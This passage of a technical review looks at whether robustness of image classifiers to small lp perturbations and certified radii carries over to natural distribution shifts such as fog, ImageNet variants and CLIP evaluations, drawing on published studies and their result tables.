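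Thresholding, which lets MNIST networks resist small $\ell_\infty$ changes, illustrates the cause. If a network turns every pixel darker than 0.5 black, it erases a grey stroke of brightness 0.45, even when a person can see that the stroke turns a 1 into a 4. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST contains only clean, centred digits, where features that have little to do with a digit's identity can still predict its label. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and hardly changes under $\ell_\infty$ noise of 0.4. Training on shifted and rotated digits weakened such shortcuts and made the robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

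The problem is milder in smaller balls. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) inspected counterexamples that the verifier α,β-CROWN had found at an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.03. They judged the network's label defensible for about one in eight counterexamples on an MNIST network, such as a 0 that also looked like a 6, and about one in eighteen on a CIFAR-10 network. In those cases, a small radius does not indicate a fault in the network.

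### The search for a better distance

Tramèr and colleagues prove that replacing pixel distance with a distance that perfectly reflects meaning would be as hard as building a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, giving each new image the label of its nearest labelled example would never produce an error.

An imperfect distance may still be better than an $\ell_p$ norm. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which compares the internal activations that two images produce in a neural network and correlates well with human judgements of similarity. But LPIPS is itself vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *E-LPIPS* (2019) reports attacks that barely changed an image but produced an LPIPS distance from the original 1.7 to 3.1 times the average between two different images in the dataset. Averaging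 the distance over many random transformations of the images made it more robust to attack.

### How much room the classes leave

Current radii may be far below the distance at which true labels begin to change. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between training images from different classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance | Usual attack radius |
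|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

Three SVHN images were left out because they were duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes, also contained a few such images.

Half the distance matters because a theorem guarantees a classifier with a radius at least that large everywhere and no errors on the data. Suppose that any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and that the classifier labels each input with the class of the nearest image that could ever occur. An input less than $r$ from an image of class $y$ must be more than $r$ from every image of another class, so its label is $y$. On CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106, which is more than three times the usual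 attack radius and just enough to cover brightening by 0.1, but too small to cover most one-pixel shifts.

However, the human study of MNIST casts doubt on half the distance as a safe limit. That limit would be 0.37 for MNIST, yet people relabelled at least a fifth of the digits after changes of only 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues also cite *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018), in which changes of 25/255, or 0.098, slightly below the supposed limit of 0.106, reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images.

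Both results can be right because they concern different images. Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in the datasets, and the altered digits may be too unlike ordinary MNIST digits ever to appear in such a dataset. A ball of radius 0.37 may then be safe as long as new data resemble MNIST. Under a distribution shift, faint or untidy digits may become common, and the same ball may contain digits whose true labels differ.

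The theorem also gives no method for training such a classifier. It assumes knowledge of every image that could occur, and a finite training set may be a poor substitute. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that even when the classes are well separated, an image can lie closer to an image of another class than to any of its own. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) tested different amounts of training noise on CIFAR-10 and found the best overall accuracy at less than a fifth of the amount that the class separation would suggest. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the gap between theory and practice, since the robust networks they examined did much better on training images than on test images.

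### A minimum requirement, not a description of use

Defenders of small radii reply that they never meant the ball to cover every input a network will meet. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* acknowledges that no distance measures human similarity perfectly, and it uses $\ell_p$ norms mainly because earlier work did. Ian Goodfellow, who helped popularise the $\ell_p$ problem, co-authored *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, which says that he and his colleagues intended the problem as a toy. Evaluation is easy because a slightly altered image can simply keep the original's label, and they hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. The paper concludes that the best solutions so far do not seem to. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that research on small changes can still be useful as basic science.

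On this view, robustness in a small ball is necessary but not sufficient. An attacker who can crop or repaint an image can also make an invisible change, so a network that fails against invisible changes also fails against this stronger attacker.

This argument holds for attackers, who search for the nearest misclassified input, but not for natural shifts, which involve no such search. Small radii alone therefore do not show that a network is unfit for use in fog.

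Training for larger radii also usually lowers ordinary accuracy. Goodfellow suggests, as his own view, weighing this loss by how often attacks occur. His paper compares an undefended network with two adversarially trained ones. The better of the two trained networks was worth using only if at least 7.1 percent of inputs came from an attacker, and the other was never the best choice. Where there is no attacker, lower ordinary accuracy is worthwhile only if robust training improves accuracy on the shifted data.

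### Where the two views part

Experiments can test whether robustness to small changes carries over to shifted data. If it does, networks with larger radii should lose less accuracy after a shift than equally accurate networks with smaller radii. The results so far are mixed, since adversarial training helped with noise and some kinds of blur but did almost nothing for rotations.

The two sides also disagree about how useful a certificate is once the data have changed. A foggy photograph can have as large a certified radius as a clear one, but the radius doesn't show whether the prediction is correct, which is what users want to know. Certified accuracy on the original test set may not predict accuracy on foggy photographs well.

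Specifying the shift directly may avoid the need for pixel distance. Three numbers describe a rotation combined with a translation, so Engstrom and colleagues could search the possibilities thoroughly. No comparable description exists for photographs from a new city or a new hospital. Gilmer and colleagues recommend leaving whole families of transformations out of training and measuring accuracy on those to account for changes that nobody can list in advance.

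## Whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to shifted data

Experiments on this question usually measure accuracy under attack within a ball of fixed size and rarely compute radii. This accuracy can overstate the share of images with radii at least that large. A bigger difficulty is that adversarial training also lowers standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images from the training distribution), which strongly predicts accuracy on shifted data. A fair comparison therefore has to account for standard accuracy.

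### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test conditions. Of these networks, 78 had ordinary training, 86 used a method meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or training on corrupted images, and 30 used far more training data than ImageNet provides.

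Among the ordinary networks, standard accuracy $x$ predicted accuracy on a shifted dataset closely. The relationship was nearly a straight line once both accuracies were converted to log-odds:

$$\log\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a\,\log\frac{x}{1-x} + b.$$

Here $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary network with standard accuracy $x$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each shift. Effective robustness is the amount by which a network $f$ exceeds this expectation:

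$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

Here $\rho$ is a difference between accuracies, not a radius. A network can have a high $\rho$ and still be a poor choice. Suppose an ordinary network is 76 percent accurate on standard images and 60 percent on shifted ones, and adversarial training lowers these figures to 60 and 52 percent. If ordinary networks with 60 percent standard accuracy usually reach 45 percent on the shifted images, the adversarially trained network has an effective robustness of 7 points. But its accuracy on the shifted images is still 8 points lower than the original network's. Taori and colleagues call this second difference relative robustness, and they look for methods that improve both.

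### Weak transfer to new datasets

Four of the natural shifts in the study are datasets collected separately from ImageNet's test set. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure, ObjectNet contains household objects photographed in people's homes, and the other two contain single video frames. For the networks not trained in the ordinary way, Taori and colleagues calculated the correlation between effective robustness on each dataset and robustness to two kinds of synthetic change. The attacks allowed $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 2/255 and $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.5.

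| New dataset | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Video frames (ImageNet-Vid) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Video frames (YTBB) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Even the strongest correlation with robustness to attacks, 0.36, accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation between networks. The YTBB result is also the least reliable, because the dataset's categories match ImageNet's poorly and standard accuracy is a weaker predictor of the results there.

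The study also included ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Effective robustness on these photographs did not correlate with robustness to either kind of synthetic change.

### Gains on video frames and artistic renditions

Adversarially trained networks did better on another test on the same videos. For each chosen frame, the test takes up to 20 neighbouring frames that look similar to a person, and counts the network as correct only if it classifies all of them correctly. The neighbouring frames act like a small ball of real images, so this is the natural shift where one would most expect larger radii to help.

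Adversarial training did help, giving networks an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid and 4.9 points on YTBB. However, it lowered their accuracy on the chosen frames so much that they usually did worse overall. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version on ImageNet-Vid and 0.7 points less accurate on YTBB. Their predictions were more consistent from frame to frame than their accuracy would suggest, but an ordinary ResNet-50 still classified more sets of frames correctly.

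ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, provides better evidence for a useful benefit. On this dataset, one adversarially trained network in the study had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than the network without adversarial training. A plausible reason is that renditions change textures more than shapes, and Utrera and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks rely more on shapes. Adversarial training can therefore help with a shift far larger than any certified ball, but the effect depends on which features the shift changes.

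### Why noise and fog have opposite effects

Image frequencies may explain part of this pattern. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary gradually and form the broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves form the fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured how much each corruption changes each frequency. Natural images are concentrated in the low frequencies, and so are the changes made by fog and reduced contrast. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so relative to the image's own content, it is much stronger at high frequencies than at low ones.

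Ordinary networks rely heavily on fine detail. An ImageNet network trained and tested only on high frequencies that are almost invisible to a person was about 50 percent accurate. Small adversarial changes can easily disrupt such faint patterns. Adversarial training makes a network insensitive to them, which protects it against noise but makes it depend more on the low frequencies that fog alters.

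Yin and colleagues tested this explanation by adding one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an $\ell_2$ norm of 4. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more robust than the ordinary one at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest. When they added noise restricted to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

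They also put a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network that had no adversarial training. If the explanation is right, the filter should have similar effects to adversarial training, and it largely did.

| CIFAR-10 test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noisy images | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96% | 87% | 94% | 92% |
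| Shot noise | 68% | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 82% | 79% | 89% |
| Pixelated | 73% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Brighter | 95% | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 77% | 57% | 69% |
| Fog | 90% | 73% | 72% | 82% |

Part of the apparent harm comes from lower standard accuracy. The adversarially trained network is 8 points less accurate than the ordinary one on brighter images, but it is already 9 points less accurate on unaltered images, so the added brightness does not widen the gap. Fog, however, lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 6 points and the adversarially trained network's by about 15.

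The result for contrast is less clear because it depends on which ordinary network serves as the baseline. Low contrast lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 10 points and the ordinary network's by 14, so in this comparison adversarial training does no harm beyond its effect on standard accuracy. In the comparison by Ford and colleagues, the ordinary network reached 92 percent on low-contrast images, and adversarial training looked clearly harmful.

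Frequency is only a partial explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog itself fell from 96 to 91 percent at the mildest level and from 74 to 46 percent at the most severe. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but cannot ignore low frequencies without losing most of the information that identifies an object.

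The same study found that adversarial perturbations against the ordinary network were spread across all frequencies, while those against the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency. Adversarial training had increased the radius, but the nearest errors now lay in directions more like those in which natural images vary.

AutoAugment gave the best results on these corruptions, although it did not aim at larger radii. It trains on a mixture of image transformations chosen to raise standard accuracy. Its accuracy averaged 86 percent over all the corruptions, compared with 81 percent for adversarial training and 77 percent for ordinary training. It improved accuracy on both noise and fog, even though the researchers had removed brightness and contrast changes from its training mixture.

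### Spurious features and the choice of norm

Some distribution shifts, like fog, alter the features a network needs, while others leave those features intact but break a spurious correlation, such as the one between an object and its usual background. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that adversarial training can make a network rely more on spurious features like the background.

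Their argument starts with a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ as $\theta \cdot X$. An attacker who may change $X$ by up to $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm can move the prediction by at most $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm from the formula for a linear classifier's radius. Adversarial training therefore minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(|Y - \theta\cdot X| + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2\Big].$$

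The second term penalizes weights with a large dual norm, whether or not those weights belong to features that determine $Y$. Suppose $Y$ equals a core feature $x_1$, and a spurious feature $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in training. Weights of $(1, 0)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ then give identical predictions on the training data, but they differ in how far an attacker can move the prediction.

| Attacker's norm | Dual norm | Largest effect per unit of $\epsilon$, core feature only | Largest effect per unit of $\epsilon$, weight split equally |
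|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$ | 1 | 0.71 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | 1 | 1 |

Splitting the weight between two features helps against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attackers because they have to divide a limited budget between the features, but it doesn't help against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, who can change every feature by the full amount at once.

For $\ell_\infty$, the result depends on the scale of the spurious feature. If $x_2$ is always three times $x_1$, a weight of $\tfrac13$ on $x_2$ alone gives the same predictions, and the attacker's largest effect falls from 1 to $\tfrac13$. Adversarial training in $\ell_\infty$ then favours the spurious feature. Moayeri and colleagues find the same conditions in a simulation with two core and three spurious features. Training against $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacks shifts weight to the spurious features,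 while training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks does so only when those features are larger in scale than the core ones.

Larger radii then come with less robustness to shift. In the example, the weights $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ are more robust to a small $\ell_2$ change, but if $x_2$ stops following $x_1$ in new data, half of the prediction becomes meaningless.

Moayeri and colleagues looked for this effect in 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two architectures and five training radii in each of two norms. One test used objects that had been pasted onto backgrounds from either images of the same class or randomly chosen images. Compared with same-class backgrounds, random backgrounds lowered accuracy by a relative 9.7 percent for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 18.9 percent for the ResNet-50 trained at an $\ell_2$ radius of 5.

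They ran a similar test on Waterbirds, a dataset of images of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In 95 percent of the training images, the background matches the bird. They retrained only the last layer of each network and compared the network's accuracy on matching and mismatched images.

| Test | $\ell_2$-trained networks that lost more than the ordinary network | $\ell_\infty$-trained networks that lost more than the ordinary network |
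|---|---|---|
| Random instead of same-class backgrounds | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds, mismatched instead of matching backgrounds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The pattern agrees with the theory. The evidence is strong for $\ell_2$ training, while the results for $\ell_\infty$ training are close to what chance would give.

Moayeri and colleagues also measured what share of their standard accuracy networks kept on corrupted images and on ObjectNet, where backgrounds and viewpoints are unusual. Adversarially trained networks kept roughly the same share as ordinary ones on corrupted images but a smaller share on ObjectNet. This comparison controls for standard accuracy less well than the curve Taori and colleagues fitted, because less accurate ordinary networks may also keep a smaller share. But the two studies' results are consistent, since ObjectNet also had the most negative correlation in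 the earlier one.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) qualifies the earlier theory by analysing a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature. Training on data with small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can reduce reliance on the spurious feature when the spurious correlation is moderate. When the correlation is very strong, this benefit remains only if the core feature separates the classes more clearly than the spurious one. If the spurious feature separates them more clearly, training with either $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can worsen performance under shift. The experiments use synthetic two-dimensional data, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure how clearly a feature separates the classes in real images. Their results could explain why the $\ell_\infty$ networks gave mixed results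 on backgrounds, but nobody can yet use them to predict the outcome on a particular image dataset.

### Accuracy under attack on shifted images

A network might also lose its robustness to attack when the data change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *OODRobustBench* with 706 networks, most of them adversarially trained, and 23 dataset shifts (natural shifts and corruptions). They attacked the shifted images with the same kind and size of perturbation as in training.

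Accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 for $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255, by 20 points for $\ell_2$ changes of 0.5, and by 27 points on ImageNet for $\ell_\infty$ changes of 4/255. On CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ changes, fog lowered accuracy under attack by 30 points and low contrast lowered it by 32.

| CIFAR-10 network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images | Accuracy under attack, standard images | Accuracy under attack, shifted images |
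|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM, large version | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| HAT | 88.1% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 35.1% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% |
| FBF | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |

Improvements in robustness on standard images partly carry over to shifted images. Li and colleagues emphasise that the most robust networks lose the most accuracy under attack when the data shifts. BDM loses 26 points and FBF loses 18. But BDM starts from a higher accuracy under attack and keeps 63 percent of it, compared with 58 percent for FBF.

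For most shifts, a linear fit using networks' accuracy under attack on standard images explained more than 90 percent of the variation in their accuracy under attack on shifted images. The exceptions include noise, fog and contrast. Some networks also fell far below the trend. Under Gaussian noise, HAT lost 46 points, compared with an average loss of 9.

Li and colleagues estimate the limit of current methods by extending each line to a hypothetical network with 100 percent accuracy under attack on standard images. Averaged over the dataset shifts, the estimated limit is 66 percent for CIFAR-10 in $\ell_\infty$, 71 percent for CIFAR-10 in $\ell_2$ and 43 percent for ImageNet. For fog on ImageNet, the line is so flat that 10 extra points on standard images bring only about 1 extra point on foggy ones. These limits assume that the lines stay straight far beyond the best existing networks, so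 they are better read as a description of current methods than as a forecast.

A network with larger radii than another on a test set also tends to have larger radii on many kinds of shifted images, but the radii on shifted images are smaller than those measured on the test set.

### CLIP and other vision-language models

CLIP handles natural shifts well without having large radii, so large radii are not necessary for robustness to such shifts. It learns from hundreds of millions of captioned images and classifies a picture by checking which of several phrases, such as "a photo of a dog", matches it best. It can therefore classify images from datasets it was not trained on.

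More varied training data was the most successful remedy for natural shifts in the study by Taori and colleagues, although the gains were small. At best, it reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing. CLIP does much better on ImageNet-A, where ordinary networks weaker than a ResNet-50 get almost nothing right. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy there by about 45 points with one method and 50 with another, so the original model must be more than 45 percent accurate.

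Yet CLIP's robustness radii are tiny. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of defences for vision-language models, reports that an $\ell_\infty$ change of at most 1/255 is enough to overturn CLIP's predictions. CIFAR-10 networks are usually tested at eight times that distance.

The fine-tuning results seem to suggest that enlarging CLIP's radii destroys its robustness to natural shifts. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*. They tested 22 vision-language models, including six CLIP models with adversarial fine-tuning. These six were about as accurate as ordinary CLIP on ImageNet, but less accurate on ImageNet-A, where they averaged 34 percent, and on photographs of objects with misleading words attached, where they averaged 32 percent. Jia and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning against synthetic changes does not generalise well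 to difficult natural images and may make some weaknesses worse.

SigLIP2, a newer family of models also trained on images and text but without adversarial fine-tuning, performed best overall in their test. The comparison is limited because two of the test sets are not random samples of the images a model would receive in use. ImageNet-A consists of images selected to fool one older network, and another set contains generated images that the researchers optimised to fool a classifier.

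A further experiment suggests that the fine-tuning data, rather than the larger radii, may have caused the loss of accuracy. Briefly fine-tuning a model on a narrow dataset can erase much of what it learned from a broad one. *Double Visual Defense* instead used adversarial training from the start, on varied images with captions. The resulting model, ΔCLIP, matched or exceeded ordinary CLIP models on unaltered images from a broad range of datasets. On a dataset of car types, its accuracy under attack was almost seven times that of the next most robust model. The explanation also fits the two fine-tuned models, which had held up fairly well on ImageNet and lost accuracy mainly on other datasets.

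ΔCLIP is the best evidence so far that a model can have larger radii while keeping CLIP's performance on natural shifts. Ordinary CLIP models perform about as well on these shifts without larger radii, so ΔCLIP doesn't show that larger radii improve performance there.

### Comparisons at similar standard accuracy

Standard accuracy remains a confounder in current comparisons. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, and still finds a substantial loss of accuracy from adversarial training. Its adversarially trained ImageNet networks range from 50 to 84 percent accuracy on unaltered images. When networks differ this much, a plain correlation between robustness to small perturbations and performance on shifted data may mostly reflect which networks are better classifiers.

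Simple correlations also depend on the size of the attack. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) correlated accuracy under attack with many other benchmarks. The correlations varied widely between benchmarks, and some changed considerably as the attack grew stronger. Benchmarks of how closely a model's behaviour resembles a person's often correlated negatively with accuracy under the stronger attacks.

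Li and colleagues report the most direct comparison. On CIFAR-10, they found no evident correlation between accuracy on standard images under attack and accuracy on shifted images without attack. On ImageNet, the correlation was weak.

| CIFAR-10 network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training in $\ell_\infty$ | 83.4% | 49.4% | 64.6% |
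| Training against the worst of several kinds of attack | 84.0% | 25.6% | 68.1% |
| Training against small spatial distortions | 86.2% | 0.1% | 66.8% |
| CARD-Deck, designed for corruptions | 96.5% | 1.0% | 83.5% |

The first three networks have similar standard accuracy. Their accuracy under attack ranges from 49 percent to almost zero, but their accuracy on shifted images differs by less than 4 points. The network most robust to attack is the least accurate of the three on shifted images. The architectures differ, so the small differences in the last column mean little. CARD-Deck has almost no robustness to attack and is by far the most accurate on shifted images, largely because it is also the most accurate on standard ones.

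Among networks with equal standard accuracy, the average relationship between radii and accuracy on shifted data is close to zero, but this average combines positive and negative effects. Larger radii tend to go with higher accuracy on noise, some kinds of blur, neighbouring video frames and artistic renditions, but with lower accuracy on fog and, for networks trained in $\ell_2$, on images with unfamiliar backgrounds. For a new dataset such as ImageNetV2, knowing a network's radii barely helps predict its accuracy once its standard accuracy is known.

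## What a certificate says about an input from a shifted distribution

A certificate applies to a single input, regardless of where that input came from. If a network labels a foggy photograph "ship" with a certified radius of 0.5, the certificate proves that every image within 0.5 of the photograph also receives the label "ship", but not that the photograph shows a ship.

Certified accuracy on a test set averages over the distribution of that test set. It bounds accuracy on new data only if the shift moves inputs by short distances. For larger shifts, each new input needs its own certificate. A verifier can compute one for any input, but in use the true labels are unknown. If $R(x)$ is the certified radius of an input from the new distribution $Q$, certified accuracy at $r$ is

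$$\Pr_Q[R(x) \ge r] \;-\; \Pr_Q[R(x) \ge r \ \text{and} \ \hat y(x) \neq y].$$

Certified accuracy is the share of inputs with large certified radii minus the share that have such radii but wrong predictions. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the first share, but estimating the second requires labels. Without labels, the first share is only an upper bound on certified accuracy.

### Constant predictions and correct predictions

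Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates are easy to misread. Papers usually describe a certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. This assumes that the prediction is correct, which researchers can check on labeled test sets. Inputs in deployment have no labels, so the radius can be read only as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. If an attacker has already altered the input, the prediction may be wrong, and the certificate then guarantees that no change within the radius will correct it.

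An extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same class 75 percent of the vote everywhere. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of $0.5 \times 0.674 \approx 0.34$. On ten equally common classes, the classifier is wrong 90 percent of the time. If the favoured class disappears from the data, accuracy drops to zero and every radius stays the same. Real networks are not this bad, but the example shows that a certificate alone cannot be evidence of a correct prediction.

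Cullen and colleagues expect users to take "guaranteed" as a promise of security in general. A company that believes its model is certifiably robust may then see no need for other safeguards, and the certificate becomes "security theater". This is a prediction about how people will behave, and they call for research on how the way certificates are presented affects users' expectations. They also want researchers to put radii in context, because a ball of radius 2 might contain all the other images in a dataset or none of them.

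*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends certification as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses and a way to end the cycle of new defences and new attacks. Cullen and colleagues agree about what the theorems prove and concede that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement, but they fear that complacency will cancel it out.

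### Certified radii on corrupted images

Certified radii can also shrink when the data change. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, tested three ways of training the base network for randomized smoothing. The first trains the network on noisy images, SmoothAdv adds adversarial training of the smoothed classifier, and MACER adds a term that rewards larger certified radii.

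They computed new certificates for the images in CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test set at five levels of severity. They sorted the corruptions by the frequencies that each one mainly affects:

- **High:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, pixelation and JPEG compression.
- **Middle:** four kinds of blur and elastic distortion.
- **Low:** brightness, fog, frost, snow and reduced contrast.

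With all three training methods, the average certified radius fell most on the low-frequency group, by up to 54 percent at the highest severity. This was true of SmoothAdv and MACER even though they had larger radii than plain noise training on unaltered images. With plain noise training, the average radius fell by 6 percent for high frequencies, 23 percent for middle ones and 35 percent for low ones, averaged over the five severities. Within the low-frequency group, brightness reduced the average radius by only 5 percent, while fog reduced it by 59 percent and low contrast by 70 percent.

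To check that the pattern was not limited to these corruptions, Sun and colleagues added single wave patterns with an $\ell_2$ norm of 4 to the test images, as Yin and colleagues had done for ordinary accuracy, and then certified the altered images. The average radius stayed high for high-frequency patterns but was below 0.3 for low and middle frequencies with all three methods. Certificates for the original images could not cover any of these changes, because with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 100,000 noisy copies no certified radius can exceed 0.95.

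### Whether the networks or the images are to blame

Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness to the networks' training with Gaussian noise, which exposes them to little low-frequency change. The corrupted images must still contain enough information to identify the objects, because other networks, designed to withstand corruptions, stay accurate on all three groups at every severity.

However, this argument compares accuracy in one set of networks with radii in another, and an image can be easy to label and still have a small radius. Suppose a corruption reduces contrast to a quarter of its original level, and a classifier first restores the contrast perfectly. Its predictions are the same as for the original images, but restoration multiplies any change to the faded image by four, so every radius shrinks to a quarter of its original size.

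Restoring the contrast also amplifies the noise that smoothing adds, from $\sigma = 0.25$ to $\sigma = 1$. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) reports average radii on unaltered CIFAR-10 images of 0.424 for plain noise training at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 0.511 at $\sigma = 1$. Even with perfect contrast correction, the average on the faded images would be $0.511/4 \approx 0.13$, which is 70 percent below the 0.424 for unaltered images. Part of the fall on low-contrast images therefore probably comes from the images themselves, and the same may be true of fog, which also reduces contrast.

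The average certified radius is also a poor measure of how much worse the predictions have become, because of the sensitivity to easy images that Sun, Mao and colleagues criticised. The radius shrinks by a quarter when the correct class's vote share drops from 99.9 to 99 percent.

### How much FourierMix repaired

Sun, Mehra and colleagues propose FourierMix, a training method that spreads the changes to training images over all frequencies. It splits each image into its wave patterns, randomly changes their strength and position, and reassembles the image. It then blends the result with the original and with geometrically transformed copies, such as rotated ones. A consistency term added to the loss trains the network to give similar predictions on all these versions and on noisy copies of each.

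| Average certified radius, CIFAR-10 | Noise only | Noise and a simpler consistency term | FourierMix and its consistency term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0.461 | 0.535 | 0.535 |
| High-frequency corruptions | 0.435 | 0.520 | 0.521 |
| Middle-frequency corruptions | 0.353 | 0.451 | 0.473 |
| Low-frequency corruptions | 0.301 | 0.346 | 0.384 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.235 | 0.275 |
| Low contrast | 0.137 | 0.185 | 0.220 |
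| All 15 corruptions | 0.363 | 0.439 | 0.460 |

FourierMix raised the average radius over all corruptions by 27 percent, but most of this gain does not depend on its augmented images. Noise training with a simpler consistency term achieved almost four fifths of the gain, while FourierMix without a consistency term reached an average radius of only 0.388. The augmented images helped most on low-frequency corruptions, where the radius was still 28 percent below its value on unaltered images, compared with 35 percent for plain noise training.

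On ImageNet, corruptions reduced the average radius from 0.600 to 0.256 with plain noise training and from 0.750 to 0.397 with FourierMix. Noise training with the simpler consistency term reached 0.395 on the corrupted images, so FourierMix improved the overall average by only 0.002.

### Later tests of smoothed classifiers

Jeong and colleagues repeated the measurement on CIFAR-10-C with seven training methods, including their own, CAT-RS, which trains for less robustness on images where the vote is divided. Fog and low contrast again gave the smallest average radii with every method. They also report accuracy, so readers can distinguish wrong predictions from shrinking radii. The table shows four of the methods, with accuracy first and the average certified radius second.

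| Training method | Unaltered | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 76.6%, 0.424 | 52.4%, 0.197 | 39.4%, 0.146 |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4%, 0.544 | 45.4%, 0.279 | 34.8%, 0.228 |
| MACER | 79.5%, 0.531 | 53.8%, 0.266 | 42.8%, 0.195 |
| CAT-RS | 76.3%, 0.562 | 51.4%, 0.293 | 37.8%, 0.228 |

The average radius counts wrong predictions as zero, so dividing it by accuracy gives the mean radius of correctly classified images. With plain noise training, this mean falls from 0.55 on unaltered images to 0.38 on images with fog. Accuracy also falls by about a third, so the two declines contribute about equally to the drop in the average radius.

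Larger certified radii in fog did not mean higher accuracy. SmoothAdv's average radius in fog was 42 percent larger than that of plain noise training, but its accuracy was 7 points lower. CAT-RS had the highest accuracy averaged over all 15 corruptions, at 70.1 percent, but was no more accurate than plain noise training in fog or at low contrast. Jeong and colleagues used only 100 images for each corruption and severity, so differences of a few points mean little.

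Studies of natural shifts differ on how well certified robustness generalises. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) concludes that certified robustness from smoothing does generalise to new domains, including a real shift in medical data. It tested certificates for pixel changes and for five deformations, such as rotation and scaling. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) treats generalisation across domains as an unsolved problem, attributes it to spurious correlations, and proposes training networks to rely on causal features. These conclusions are compatible if shifted inputs can still be certified, but with smaller radii or less often.

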